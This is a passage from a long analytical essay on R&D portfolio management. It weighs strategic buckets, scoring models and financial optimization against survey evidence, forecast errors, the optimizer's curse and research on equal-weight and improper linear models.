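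A firm with buckets can get the same information by comparing the last project it funded in each bucket with the best project still waiting in the others. But it has to check deliberately, whereas the Royal Bank's managers saw the conflict every time. The Royal Bank's approach, however, requires someone to take money away from projects already on the list. Those projects' supporters will object, and several rounds give them several chances to lobby.

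As a milder adjustment, Cooper and colleagues also suggest that managers change the criteria at the gates to favour types of project the portfolio lacks. The mix then improves gradually as new projects arrive.

### The argument over buckets

Supporters of buckets point to the gap between firms' stated strategies and their spending. One executive told Cooper and colleagues that his business would grow rapidly through product leadership, but most of its R&D money was going to maintenance and small modifications. This can happen without anyone deciding it, because small projects with reliable forecasts can win each comparison with a large, uncertain one until no money is left for the large ones. *Where Are All the Breakthrough New Products?* (2013) therefore recommends that management reserve money for different types of project, including breakthroughs.

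Buckets also spare managers from comparing very different projects. A firm can usually predict the costs and benefits of improving an existing factory quite well, but it may have very little information about a new product at an early stage. Within a bucket, the estimates are more likely to be similarly reliable, and the firm can use different criteria for each type of project.

Opponents reply that every project should compete with every other. If all the cost reductions are better than all the new products, all the money should go to cost reductions. Buckets can lead a firm to fund a project in a weak bucket instead of a better one in a strong bucket. Senior managers also have to divide the money between buckets before looking at particular projects, which Cooper and colleagues admit can be arduous and rather hypothetical.

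Both arguments are sound, but they rest on different assumptions about the estimates. The opponents are right if the firm's estimates are comparable across project types. In the example above, the equal split then yields 3 less than the single ranking. But suppose the firm's method undervalues platforms because it leaves out the later products that a platform makes possible. The equal split then yields more if the better platform is worth more than 11, almost 40 percent above its estimate of 8. If it is worth 16, the equal split yields 28 and the single ranking only 23.

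So a firm using buckets should have some reason to think its estimates are biased against the work it is protecting. It could compare the results of past projects of each type with their forecasts. If long-term projects have usually done worse than forecast, as enthusiasts' projects sometimes do, a bucket for them will make the portfolio worse. Some firms may also have reasons to use buckets that aren't reflected in any project's value, such as keeping a research group together.

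A firm also doesn't have to fund bad projects just to fill a bucket. It can require every project to pass the same minimum standard and leave money unspent when too few do. This limits the loss, because the firm may still fund a mediocre project in one bucket over a good one in another, but it won't fund a hopeless one. The firm still has to judge unlike projects by one standard, though a rough pass mark is easier to agree on than a full ranking.

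A bucket also does not protect any particular project inside it. New proposals tend to look better than half-finished projects because their problems have not appeared yet. If managers re-rank the projects every few months and always move money to the top ones, they may never finish anything. Firms with long projects mostly kept the commitments they had made to their teams, even when something better came along, while firms in fast-moving markets were more willing to move people. A firm that sets up a bucket for long-term research probably needs to keep such commitments too, or the projects will keep changing even though the money stays in the bucket.

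### When buckets help in theory

Two theoretical papers look at when buckets are useful. Neither tests its results on actual firms, so they are better for identifying which factors matter than for setting budgets.

Chao and Kavadias (2008), in *A Theoretical Framework for Managing the New Product Development Portfolio*, study how a firm should divide its effort between incremental and radical innovation. In their model the balance depends on how long the firm commits its resources, and two features of its surroundings push it in opposite directions:

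- Complexity is the number of unknown connections between the technology and market factors that determine how well a product performs. More complexity favours radical innovation.
- Instability is the chance that those relationships will change. More instability favours incremental innovation.

For example, changing one part of a complex product such as an engine may make the others work worse, so a firm that only tries small changes can get stuck with a mediocre design. It may have to change many parts together to find a better one. But a radical redesign takes years, and if customers' needs change in the meantime, the firm may finish a product that nobody wants, whereas a small improvement brings returns before those needs change.

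A firm that doesn't know how its technology fits together has a reason to spend more on radical work, but a market that keeps shifting is a reason to spend less. Being in an uncertain industry therefore isn't enough to justify a larger bucket for radical work. Many firms face both kinds of uncertainty and would need some idea of which is worse.

*Strategic Resource Allocation* deals with who should decide how much money a project gets. Senior managers control the budget, but project managers know more about their own projects. Senior managers may get the amount wrong if they set it themselves, but delegating the decision means giving up control. In the model, neither approach is always best, though delegating works better for more challenging projects.

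The result also depends on how severely the firm penalizes project managers for failure. A heavy penalty can lead the firm to choose narrower projects and turn down profitable ones. But it also makes strategic buckets work better, and they may even match the best possible allocation. This is probably because managers who face no penalty ask for money whatever they think of their chances, while those who face one ask only when they expect to succeed. If so, a firm that sets up a bucket for risky research and promises never to blame anyone for failure should expect more requests for that money, but should trust them less.

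## Which methods go with better portfolios?

Firms that choose projects mainly by estimated financial value tend to rate their own portfolios lower than firms that rely on strategic buckets or scoring models. The best-known evidence is a 1990s survey of 205 North American businesses, and a smaller Australian survey partly agrees. These results are a reason not to choose projects by financial ranking alone. They are weaker evidence that a firm would improve its portfolio by changing its method, because nearly all of them compare managers' opinions at a single point in time. The results also don't measure how well optimization works.

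### The survey of 205 businesses

After interviewing people at leading firms, Cooper and colleagues surveyed a larger sample. The Industrial Research Institute helped them design and carry out the survey, and Esso Chemical Canada and a research centre at McMaster University paid for it, according to the acknowledgements in *R & D portfolio management best practices* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 1997).

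The table gives the share of businesses that used each kind of method, the share that relied on it most, and what Cooper and Edgett report about the resulting portfolios.

| Method | Use it | Rely on it most | Reported portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial methods | 77.3% | 40.4% | Unbalanced, with lower-value projects that fit the strategy poorly |
| Strategic methods, such as buckets | 64.8% | 26.6% | Balanced and in line with strategy |
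| Bubble charts | 40.6% | 8.3% | Balanced and in line with strategy |
| Scoring models | 37.9% | 18.3% | Balanced, with the best record for high-value projects |
| Checklists of yes-or-no questions | 17.5% | 2.7% | No result reported |

"Financial methods" here means rating or ranking projects by monetary value. The measures Cooper and Edgett include are net present value, expected commercial value, return on investment, economic value added (profit after a charge for the capital used) and payback period. A firm counts as a user whether it lists its projects by payback period on a single sheet of paper or builds a decision tree for every project.

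Managers judged their portfolios on six measures, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The later Australian survey used the same six, and its averages were nearly identical to the North American ones:

| Measure | Australian average |
|---|---|
| Projects fit the business's objectives and strategy | 3.8 |
| The portfolio contains only high-value projects | 3.3 |
| The breakdown of spending reflects the strategy | 3.2 |
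| Projects finish on time | 3.0 |
| The portfolio has a good balance of long and short, risky and safe projects | 2.9 |
| The number of projects suits the people, time and money available | 2.6 |

*Portfolio management for new product development* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 2001) reports that financial methods gave the worst results overall on these measures, although they were the most popular and the most rigorous. The top-performing firms relied more on strategic and scoring methods.

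The choice of measures puts financial methods at some disadvantage. Two of the six measures are about strategy, and only one is about value, which financial rankings are meant to maximize. A firm could pick profitable projects very well and still get a mediocre total. But the choice of measures can't fully explain the low scores, because the firms that relied on financial methods also did poorly on value.

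The value question is about the quality of the typical project, not the total worth of the portfolio. Suppose one firm has three projects that will each earn 10 after costs, and another has the same three plus five smaller ones that will each earn 2. The second portfolio is worth 40 and the first only 30, but a manager at the second firm would find it harder to say that the portfolio contains only high-value projects. If financial methods lead firms to approve many small, profitable projects, those methods will score worse on this question even where the extra projects made the firm richer.

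Strategic fit may still add value. *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* argues that research only creates assets, which manufacturing, marketing and sales must then turn into income. A research project outside the firm's strategy may produce something these departments never use. The two strategy questions could therefore capture value that NPV misses, if the firm's strategy is sensible.

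The method ranked worst may also have come last by only a small margin. If all 205 businesses answered, about 83 relied mainly on financial methods, 55 on strategic methods, 38 on scoring and 17 on bubble charts. In Australia, the answers to each question had a standard deviation of a little over 1 point. If the spread was similar in North America, the averages for the scoring and financial groups would have to differ by about 0.4 points on a question before chance became an unlikely explanation, and those for the bubble chart and financial groups by more than half a point. Small differences between the better methods are therefore little help to a firm choosing between strategic buckets and scoring.

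### Do the best firms combine more methods?

*New product portfolio management* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 1999) sorted the businesses into four groups: Cowboys, Crossroads, Duds and Benchmark businesses. The Benchmark businesses had the best portfolios. They put less emphasis on financial methods and more on strategic ones, and were more likely than the others to use several methods. They also had clear written procedures, applied them to every project, and had management's support.

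Cooper and Edgett report that the best performers used an average of 2.4 tools each, but this is not evidence that successful firms use unusually many methods. The five shares in the first table add up to 238 percent, so the average business in the whole survey also used about 2.4 of the five kinds. The best performers therefore used about as many as the average business, unless Cooper and Edgett counted tools differently for the best performers, for instance by treating NPV and payback period as two tools.

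Businesses commonly combined methods. More than three-quarters used financial methods, but only about half of those relied on them more than on any other method. For most businesses, the practical decision was therefore how much weight to give financial estimates rather than whether to calculate them.

Cooper and Edgett think the problem is the data rather than the financial methods themselves, because firms often lack reliable financial data when they make the main choices. That is plausible, but a scoring model often depends on the same guesses. Hoechst's model, for example, asked managers to rate a project's cash flow over five years. If poor data is the problem, financial methods should do better late in development, when firms have prototypes and customer reactions. The published comparison doesn't test this, because it doesn't separate early decisions from late ones.

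### Sixty organizations in Australia

Cooper and colleagues assumed that a firm with high ratings on the six measures would have more successful products, but did not collect data on the products. Killen, Hunt and Kleinschmidt (2008) tested this assumption in *Project portfolio management for product innovation*. In 2005 they sent 88 questions to 166 Australian organizations that managed portfolios of new products, and received 60 valid replies. The organizations came from 21 industry groups, including finance, agriculture, health and electronics. About half mainly sold services, whereas the American businesses had all made physical products.

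Alongside the six ratings, Killen and colleagues asked for three results:

- the percentage of launched products that succeeded by the organization's own criteria
- the share of revenue from products introduced in the past three years
- the share of profit from those products

On average, 59 percent of launched products succeeded. The success rate was 81 percent in the fifth of organizations with the highest portfolio ratings and 40 percent in the lowest fifth. Across all sixty organizations, the correlation between portfolio ratings and the success rate was 0.63, which is high for a survey of this kind. With so few organizations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.75, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

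The shares of revenue and profit from new products had no significant correlation with the ratings, which matters because these shares are closer than the success rate to what a firm wants from its portfolio. The success rate depends on the organization's own standard of success, and a firm can raise it by choosing safer projects. Suppose one firm launches ten small upgrades, of which nine succeed and earn 1 each, while its rival launches ten ambitious products, of which four succeed and earn 5 each. The first firm has the higher success rate, 90 percent against 40 percent, but it earns 9 while its rival earns 20.

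The survey could have missed a modest link between good portfolio management and revenue or profit. With sixty organizations, a true correlation of 0.3 would fail to reach significance about one time in three, and a correlation of 0.2 about two times in three. The share of revenue from new products also depends on the industry, because a software company replaces its products much faster than a mining company, however well each one chooses projects. This adds a lot of noise in a sample from 21 industry groups. But the survey would almost certainly have detected a link with revenue or profit as strong as the link with the success rate.

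### Does each method do what it is for?

Killen and colleagues also tested whether each kind of method delivers its intended benefit. They expected organizations that use financial methods to have high-value projects, those that use strategic methods to have spending and projects that fit their strategy, and those that use portfolio maps (such as bubble charts) to have well-balanced portfolios. They added four measures of opportunity to the six measures: whether the organization's new products develop its existing technologies, bring in new ones, take it into new kinds of product, and open new markets.

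| Method | Share using it | Significant links with the ten measures |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 77% | Better: spending reflects strategy. Worse: entering new kinds of product |
| Strategic | 56% | Better: fit with strategy, spending reflects strategy, balance, high-value projects, new technologies, new markets |
| Portfolio maps | 25% | Better: balance, fit with strategy, high-value projects, developing existing technologies |

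The tests thus linked strategic methods and maps, but not financial methods, to better portfolios. Organizations with weak portfolio ratings were also more likely to use financial methods as their main method. Killen and colleagues report no comparable results for scoring models, so the good record of scoring in North America has not been confirmed in Australia.

Killen and colleagues tested each of these three methods against the ten measures, and twelve of the thirty comparisons were significant. If no method made any difference, one or two would have been significant by chance, so some of these links are probably real. The result for entering new kinds of product is less certain, because financial methods had just two significant links, in opposite directions. If the ten measures were independent, a method that made no difference would have two or more significant links about one time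 in twelve.

The test that found no significant difference was also weak. Because 77 percent of the organizations used financial methods, Killen and colleagues were comparing about 46 users with 14 non-users. The two groups' ratings would have had to differ by roughly 0.6 points on the five-point scale for the result to be significant. Financial methods could have raised the value rating by a quarter of a point without the test detecting it.

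In Australia, using financial methods was associated with spending that reflected strategy, but North American businesses that relied mainly on financial methods had portfolios that fitted their strategies poorly. The two surveys compared different things. An organization that calculates NPVs and then divides its money into buckets counts as a user of financial methods in the Australian survey, but would not be among the North American businesses that relied mainly on them. Both results could be true if the poor fit comes from choosing projects by their financial ranking, and calculating the figures does no harm.

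### Formal rules in Brazil

Jugend, da Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Product portfolio management and performance*, asked whether methods matter more or less than having clear rules and involving several departments. They invited 496 Brazilian electronics and computer companies to fill in an online questionnaire, and 71 gave usable replies. Most of the 71 were small or medium-sized, and only 11 had 500 or more employees.

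Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements about their company on a scale from 1 to 5. Companies used financial methods the most (an average of 3.4) and scoring models the least (2.4). Jugend and colleagues then combined all the methods into a single factor and compared it with two others, formality and integration. Formality covers whether the company has explicit methods, applies them to every project in the same way, has senior managers' support for them, and sets priorities by clear rules. Integration is how far different departments take part.

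All three went with better-rated portfolios, but formality had by far the most influence. Jugend and colleagues also expected financial measures such as NPV to have a significant effect, but did not find one.

The Benchmark businesses also had explicit procedures that they applied to every project. This suggests that a firm might gain more from using one ordinary method consistently than from looking for the best method. Cooper and Edgett similarly say that the choice of tool may not be that critical, and that businesses with a systematic process do better than the rest whichever approach they take.

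The effects of formality and methods are hard to separate, though, because companies that used more methods were also more formal. Suppose a company has to write down its criteria to adopt a scoring model, and then chooses better projects because the criteria are clear. A statistical analysis that includes both factors will attribute most of the improvement to the written criteria, even though the company wrote them only because of the scoring model. The analysis would then understate how useful the scoring model was.

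The portfolio ratings in Brazil also left out the value of the projects. Respondents judged whether their company developed an adequate number of new products, had a balanced mix, and spent its resources in line with its plans, so it is not very surprising that financial methods showed no effect. The large companies reported using the most methods but rated their portfolios slightly lower than the small and medium companies did. With 11 large companies, this difference may well be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that methods have a big effect.

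### Later studies of portfolio success

Other researchers have shifted their attention from the tools to how managers make decisions. *An Empirical Investigation of the Antecedents and Outcomes of NPD Portfolio Success* (Kester, Hultink and Griffin, 2014) examines how managers' decision-making affects the quality of a new product development (NPD) portfolio, and how the portfolio in turn affects the firm's market performance. This approach is more useful because two firms can use the same scoring model very differently. Managers at one firm may argue about the ratings and act on them, while at another the head of research decides and someone fills in the scores afterwards. A survey that only records which tools a firm has would put both in the same group.

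The Industrial Research Institute, now called the Innovation Research Interchange, has also done a new study of portfolio practices and outcomes, which Cooper, Desai and colleagues (2024) present in *Strategies to Improve Portfolio Management of New Products*. Cooper and Kleinschmidt are two of the paper's four authors, so the study continues the research that began with the 205 businesses and is not an independent check on it.

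### Managers marking their own work

In the American, Australian and Brazilian surveys, the people who described their company's methods also judged its portfolio. A manager who is proud of a new selection system will probably be generous about the projects it selected. Cooper and Edgett report that higher-performing businesses rated portfolio management as much more important than poorer performers did. Those businesses may do it well because they take it seriously, or people who believe in portfolio management may rate its results more highly.

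The same problem is more serious in the comparison of the four groups of businesses. Cooper and colleagues grouped the businesses by management's view of portfolio management, then found that the group they called Benchmark had the best-rated portfolios. Managers who are satisfied with how they choose projects are likely to think well of the projects they chose.

Even so, managers may be the best judges available, because no standard measure of a portfolio's quality exists and profits in different industries are hard to compare. Killen and colleagues also described both ends of every scale in words, so that a 1 for the number of projects, for example, meant that the organization was spread far too thin. General enthusiasm should raise all the ratings together, but the links found in Australia were fairly specific. Organizations that used maps reported better balance, but did not report that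 more of their projects finished on time.

But some of the specific links may be true almost by definition. Strategic buckets tie a firm's spending to its strategy, and firms then report on the questionnaire whether their spending reflects their strategy. A firm can answer yes because it carried out the method, even if it split its money badly. Similarly, managers who look at a bubble chart every quarter have probably done something about an obvious imbalance, but the new balance may not earn more.

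The same bias should have raised the value ratings from users of financial methods, since managers who choose projects for their high NPVs ought to be especially ready to call their projects valuable. Yet in North America they gave lower ratings than the others, and in Australia they were no more positive than non-users. This is probably the best argument that the result reflects more than bias.

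Another possible explanation is that financial methods make managers harder to please. Two firms could have identical portfolios, in which a third of the projects will lose money. If one firm has calculated this, its managers might rate the portfolio's value at 3. If the other has only scores, all comfortably above its cut-off, its managers might rate it at 4. The lower rating would then come from the firm that knows more about its projects. To test this, researchers would have to compare the ratings with what the projects eventually earned.

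### Which came first

Even if every rating were accurate, the surveys would not show that the methods caused the differences. Each survey recorded firms' methods and portfolios at the same time, and well-run firms may be more likely to use certain methods.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that, whatever method they use, 100 well-run firms have portfolios that deserve a 4 and 100 badly run firms have portfolios that deserve a 3. If 20 of the well-run firms and 60 of the badly run ones rely mainly on financial methods, the financial group averages 3.25 and the others average 3.67. The survey would show a gap of about 0.4 points, enough to be statistically significant in a sample of this size, even though the methods make no difference.

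Badly run firms may rely more on financial methods. Project teams usually calculate NPVs anyway, so a firm that has never thought about its portfolio will still have these figures, and will probably name a financial method when asked which it relies on most. A firm has to set up strategic buckets deliberately. The surveys may therefore be comparing firms that manage their portfolios with firms that mostly don't. That would also explain why formality went with good ratings in both the American and Brazilian surveys.

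A poor portfolio could also lead a business to rely on financial methods. If its new products keep failing, head office may demand stricter financial justification, and the business would then report both a poor portfolio and heavy use of financial methods. Or the type of business could explain both. A company in a mature market mostly makes small improvements with predictable returns, which suits financial ranking, and it will accurately report that its portfolio is short of risky, long-term projects.

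Killen and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They advise caution because their sample is small and mixes industries, and say only that there may be a causal relationship between good portfolio management and successful products. They recommend case studies next, which would help explain how managers use a method, but a single case can't show what would have happened without it. A large company could get better evidence by introducing buckets or scoring in some randomly chosen divisions a few years before the others, then comparing what the two groups' projects earned.

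### Who ran the surveys

The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Kleinschmidt worked on the 205-business survey, the Australian survey and the 2024 study. The Australian questionnaire reused part of the North American one, so the results could be compared directly, but any fault in the reused questions carried over. Jugend's team shared no members with the others, but it based its performance questions partly on Cooper's work.

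Some of the researchers have a commercial interest too. Cooper and Edgett co-founded Stage-Gate International, which publishes their chapter on its website. The company's *Portfolio Optimization* warns that portfolio management is hard to do well with weak gates, and refers to the founders' research in support. Cooper and Edgett's chapter ends by urging readers to "choose a method and implement it", on the grounds that businesses with a systematic process do better. That claim helps to sell systematic processes, so it deserves more suspicion than the rest.

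The result against financial methods is less convenient for Cooper and his co-authors, who have spent years explaining expected commercial value and the productivity index to managers and could have sold those methods just as well. The benefit that researchers had expected from financial methods also did not appear among the Australian organizations or the Brazilian companies, and Jugend and colleagues were not members of Cooper's group. Anyone's consulting business therefore seems unlikely to have produced this pattern. Shared weaknesses in the survey questions are a more serious worry, because a survey that reuses flawed questions will reproduce the same result whether or not it is true.

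### Where an optimizer would appear in these surveys

None of the published comparisons has a separate category for optimization. In North America, 96.3 percent of businesses named one of the five kinds of method as their main one. At most 3.7 percent, or about eight businesses, could have named something else, and we have no reason to think all eight used an optimizer. This fits the earlier interviews, in which Cooper and colleagues found no mathematical programming at leading firms.

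A few more businesses may have used optimization without being counted as users, because one that fed its projects' NPVs into an optimization program might well have described this as a financial method. But there were probably too few of them to affect the average for the financial-methods group of about 83 businesses, most of which were doing something much simpler. That group's poor ratings are therefore almost no evidence of how well an optimizer would have done.

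These findings do bear on what a firm should put into an optimization program. If the financial estimates are misleading, a program that maximizes total NPV will give misleading results. But a firm can also have the program maximize the total of its projects' scores, or require it to spend a fixed share of the budget on each strategic bucket, and scoring and strategic buckets are the methods that went with better portfolios. To find out whether the program itself adds anything, researchers would need to ask firms separately how they value their projects and how they then choose among them.

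## Why might a more exact model choose no better?

A model can solve the selection problem exactly and still pick poor projects, because it starts from estimates that are often badly wrong. The projects with the highest estimates also tend to be the ones people have overestimated. Managers who choose by instinct make the same mistake, but an optimizer can add other errors, such as choosing between projects based on differences in their estimates that are too small to mean anything. A firm that records how its forecasts turned out can correct part of the problem.

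### Imaginary precision

Nearly every portfolio model that Cooper and colleagues studied implied more precision than the firm's data could support. They called this "imaginary precision" and found it in ranked lists and bubble charts as well as financial models. Some managers admitted that the elegant output had led them to believe the data were accurate. Their spreadsheets could use the same guesses to produce best cases, worst cases and sensitivity analyses.

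Reviews of finished projects suggested that forecasts of revenue and profit had been highly inaccurate at the start of development, when a firm commits serious money. Forecasts can be too low as well as too high, and Procter & Gamble's were far too low on average.

Even with good data, firms had to decide what to count in a project's value. Suppose a new product would earn 10, cost 7 to develop and launch, and use a machine that is standing idle. The project is worth 3 if the firm treats the machine as free, but loses 1 if the firm charges the project 4 for it. Some managers at one company argued that idle equipment costs nothing, and others that the company might need it next year. Firms also argued about how to count sales that a new product takes from an old one, and income after the last year of the forecast. A firm has to settle each of these questions before it can use an optimizer,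 and the answers can determine which projects the optimizer picks.

### How wrong the forecasts are

Meadows and Marquis (1968), in *Characteristics and implications of forecasting errors in the selection of R&D projects*, compared initial forecasts with results for 144 projects in five commercial laboratories. Even the most accurate initial cost forecasts explained only 25 percent of the variance in actual costs. If actual costs have a standard deviation of $4 million, knowing the forecast reduces it only to about $3.5 million (4 × √0.75).

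The initial estimates of technical and commercial success did even worse, because they did not usefully distinguish more successful projects from less successful ones. This weakens the case for expected commercial value and the productivity index, which depend on these estimates. But a laboratory has results only for the projects it funded. If it had already turned down the projects with poor odds, the remaining estimates may have been too similar to predict much.

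Meadows and Marquis also found that unsuccessful projects cost more and overran their budgets by more, on average. Most formulas use the same development cost whether a project succeeds or fails. If a project costs 10 when it succeeds and 14 when it fails, its average cost is 10.8 with an 80 percent chance of success and 13.2 with a 20 percent chance. A formula that uses 10 for both will overrate the project with the lower chance of success.

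*Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R & D Projects* likewise describes cost estimates as extremely inaccurate, though it calls the evidence limited. McKinsey's *R&D that's on time and on budget* also gives some figures, but it promotes predictive analytics, so McKinsey had a reason to stress the problem. In one group of factory-automation software projects, the average overrun was more than 10 percent, and about a fifth of the projects overran by more than 50 percent. That fifth alone would produce an average overrun of 10 percent across the group, so the other projects may have come in close to budget on average. If so, adding 10 percent to every estimate would have been wrong for nearly every project.

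### The optimizer's curse

Forecasts can be right on average and still lead to disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens whenever someone takes uncertain estimates at face value and picks the highest.

Suppose a firm is choosing among ten projects that are each worth 10. It estimates each project's value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning project's estimate averages 10 + 1.54 × 5 = 17.7. The project delivers only 10 because, although the estimates were unbiased, the firm picked the one with the highest error.

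A longer list makes the disappointment worse. With three projects the winner's estimate would average 14.2, and with thirty it would average 20.2.

In this example all the projects are equally good, so the firm loses nothing by its choice and is only wrong about what it will get. If the true values instead vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 5, as large as the errors, the winner's estimate averages 20.9 and the project delivers an average of 15.4. That is about 5.4 less than the firm expected, but 5.4 more than a random pick would average. Perfect forecasts would have yielded 17.7, so these poor estimates still provide about 70 percent of the possible gain over picking at random. The winner's curse is a good reason to distrust a forecast total, but a much weaker reason to ignore the estimates when choosing.

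Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for a choice among three alternatives, in a correction to their original article, which had understated the disappointment because of a simulation error. Here the gap between alternatives and the disappointment are both in standard deviations of the estimation error:

| Gap between true values | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
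| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

A committee that funds whatever looks most promising is as subject to the optimizer's curse as a computer program is. A ranked list and an optimizer will usually fund nearly the same projects from the same estimates, so their results will fall short of those estimates by about the same amount. When the optimizer finds a set that looks slightly better, some of the improvement is probably error. If two sets differ by one project, the error in each project's estimate has a standard deviation of 5, and the optimizer's set looks better by 3, then it is actually better only about two times in three.

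### Equal shares against mean-variance optimization

The best test of whether optimization still helps when the estimates are poor comes from the stock market. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 models, consisting of mean-variance optimization and extensions of it, with a rule that needs no estimates: put an equal share of the money in each asset. Many of the extensions were designed to cope with estimation error.

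They used seven datasets of monthly returns. For each model, they typically estimated the inputs from the past 120 months, used the model to choose a portfolio, and recorded that portfolio's return the next month. They then moved forward a month and repeated the process. They compared the results on the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation), the guaranteed return that an investor would find as attractive as the portfolio, and the amount of trading. None of the 14 models was consistently better than dividing the money equally among the assets.

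A two-asset example in DeMiguel and colleagues' 2006 draft shows how an exact model can magnify a small error in its inputs. Both assets have an expected return of 8 percent, the same volatility, and a correlation of 0.99, so the best portfolio is half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent, the model puts 635 percent of the money in the first asset and −535 percent in the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it. The assets are so alike that even a small difference in return looks like a nearly riskless profit.

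The draft also calculates that, with figures typical of the US stock market, plain mean-variance optimization would need more than 3,000 months of data (about 250 years) to beat equal shares for 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (about 500 years) for 50. Errors in estimating expected returns reduced performance much more than errors in estimating the covariances between assets.

Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, attributed the result largely to the research design, which they said focused on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. They found that mean-variance optimization often beat equal shares before trading costs. They also developed two versions that require less trading, and reported that these beat equal shares even when trading costs were high.

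The choice of data can also favour rules that compete with equal shares. Li (2016) tested 13 rules whose inventors claimed they outperformed equal shares, in the working paper *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive*. All 13 did outperform equal shares on a dataset that finance researchers commonly use. Li then drew 6,000 datasets at random from American stocks, and none of the rules significantly outperformed equal shares in more than 10 percent of them. Most did significantly worse overall.

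*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the original comparison with data up to 2023. More strategies beat equal shares than before, but none did so across all the datasets and measures. The table gives Sharpe ratios for two of the six datasets. "With hindsight" means the model chose its portfolio using the same returns it was then judged on.

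| Dataset | Equal shares | Mean-variance with hindsight | Mean-variance in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten US industries and the whole market | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Twenty groups of US shares and four market factors | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

With hindsight, optimization looks two to four times as good as equal shares. It did much worse in use, though it still clearly beat equal shares on the second dataset. Even there, it did worse than equal shares when Gelmini and Uberti compared certainty-equivalent returns instead.

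*Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) gives a theoretical explanation. Estimated strategies cannot reach the best possible Sharpe ratio when there are many assets relative to the amount of data. When there are few assets, an investor can beat equal shares by combining the equal-shares rule with an estimated one.

This doesn't mean that firms should fund every project equally. A thirtieth of what a prototype costs usually buys nothing, and DeMiguel and colleagues meant equal division as a benchmark, not as advice. R&D projects may also differ in value much more than groups of stocks do, and Li found that a wider spread of expected returns helps the optimizer. A rough ranking that separates excellent projects from hopeless ones could help a lot.

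A firm knows far less about its projects than an investor knows about shares. A share provides a new return every month, while a project may take five years to provide a single result, and provides none if the firm cancels or rejects it. A firm needs about a hundred comparable projects to measure a success rate of around 50 percent to within 10 percentage points. If it finishes ten a year, that takes a decade, and its staff and technology will have changed by then. Correlations between projects are even harder to measure, though managers can sometimes infer them from what the projects have in common.

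### Why crude scores can work

If there is too little data to find the best weights for a scoring model, simple weights may do nearly as well. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected studies in which people predicted an outcome from several pieces of information. He compared their predictions with those of formulas that added up the same information. The table shows the average correlation with the actual outcome in three of the studies.

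| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges in every study and beat the fitted weights in two. Fitted weights did best in the study with the most data, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores. Dawes reports that a fitted formula may need 15 or 20 past cases for each piece of information before it outperforms equal weights. For Hoechst's 19 scoring questions, that would be 285 to 380 finished projects with known results.

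Weights often matter little because different weighted sums of the same information mostly agree. If two criteria X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes notes that such totals generally agree as long as the criteria are not negatively correlated. In R&D the criteria may be negatively correlated, because projects with large rewards are often less likely to succeed. If the correlation between X and Y is −0.5, the correlation between the two totals falls to 0.50. This is why reasonable changes to the weights could reverse the order of the floor paint and the self-repairing coating.

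Dawes thought that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients survived, but a formula using their recorded observations predicted it. This supports having chemists and salespeople rate a project's features and using a formula to combine the ratings.

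This evidence has limits. Someone has to choose the right information for the formulas, put it on comparable scales, and know whether more of each item is better or worse. The studies also predicted outcomes such as grades and diagnoses, which are known sooner than the profits from a new material. Dawes replied that distant outcomes are harder for human judges to predict too, and that nobody had produced a case where the judges did better than the formulas. His reply is fair, but none of these studies tested choices of R&D projects. If the early ratings don't predict success, as the laboratories' probability estimates suggest may happen, no set of weights will help. The studies also compared formulas with unaided judges, not with optimizers, and a firm could feed its simple scores into an optimizer.

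### Advocates, disputed goals and explanations

People who want a project funded often supply the forecasts used to judge it. Suppose two teams have equally good projects, and one inflates its sales forecast by 20 percent. Any method that uses the forecasts will rank that team's project first. When many teams compete, the firm ends up choosing the projects whose forecasts are most inflated, whether by exaggeration or by mistake, and honest teams learn to exaggerate too.

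A persuasive advocate can also win over a committee that has no model, without giving any numbers. With a formula, a dishonest team knows exactly which number to raise, but the firm also gets a forecast it can later compare with the result.

Better forecasts won't help much if people disagree about what the projects are for. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should carry. The police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker from firing back, while opponents feared worse injuries, and each side brought in ballistics experts to support its preferred bullet. Two researchers asked the policymakers which effects mattered and had the experts rate the bullets for each effect. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the researchers used equal weights. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and less likely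 to injure people, and the city adopted it.

Firms can also separate arguments about goals from arguments about facts. In Denver, though, one option beat the existing bullet on every criterion, so the weights mattered less. A research manager choosing between quick upgrades and a long-term platform may not have such an option, and can't use a formula to decide which goal should come first.

Managers also have to defend their choices to the teams whose projects they cut. The engineers at BMW could not follow how their optimizer reached its results, and it is hard to end a team's project because of a calculation nobody can explain. Even a simple formula can be rejected. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using one for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, although it had outperformed clinicians in a published comparison.

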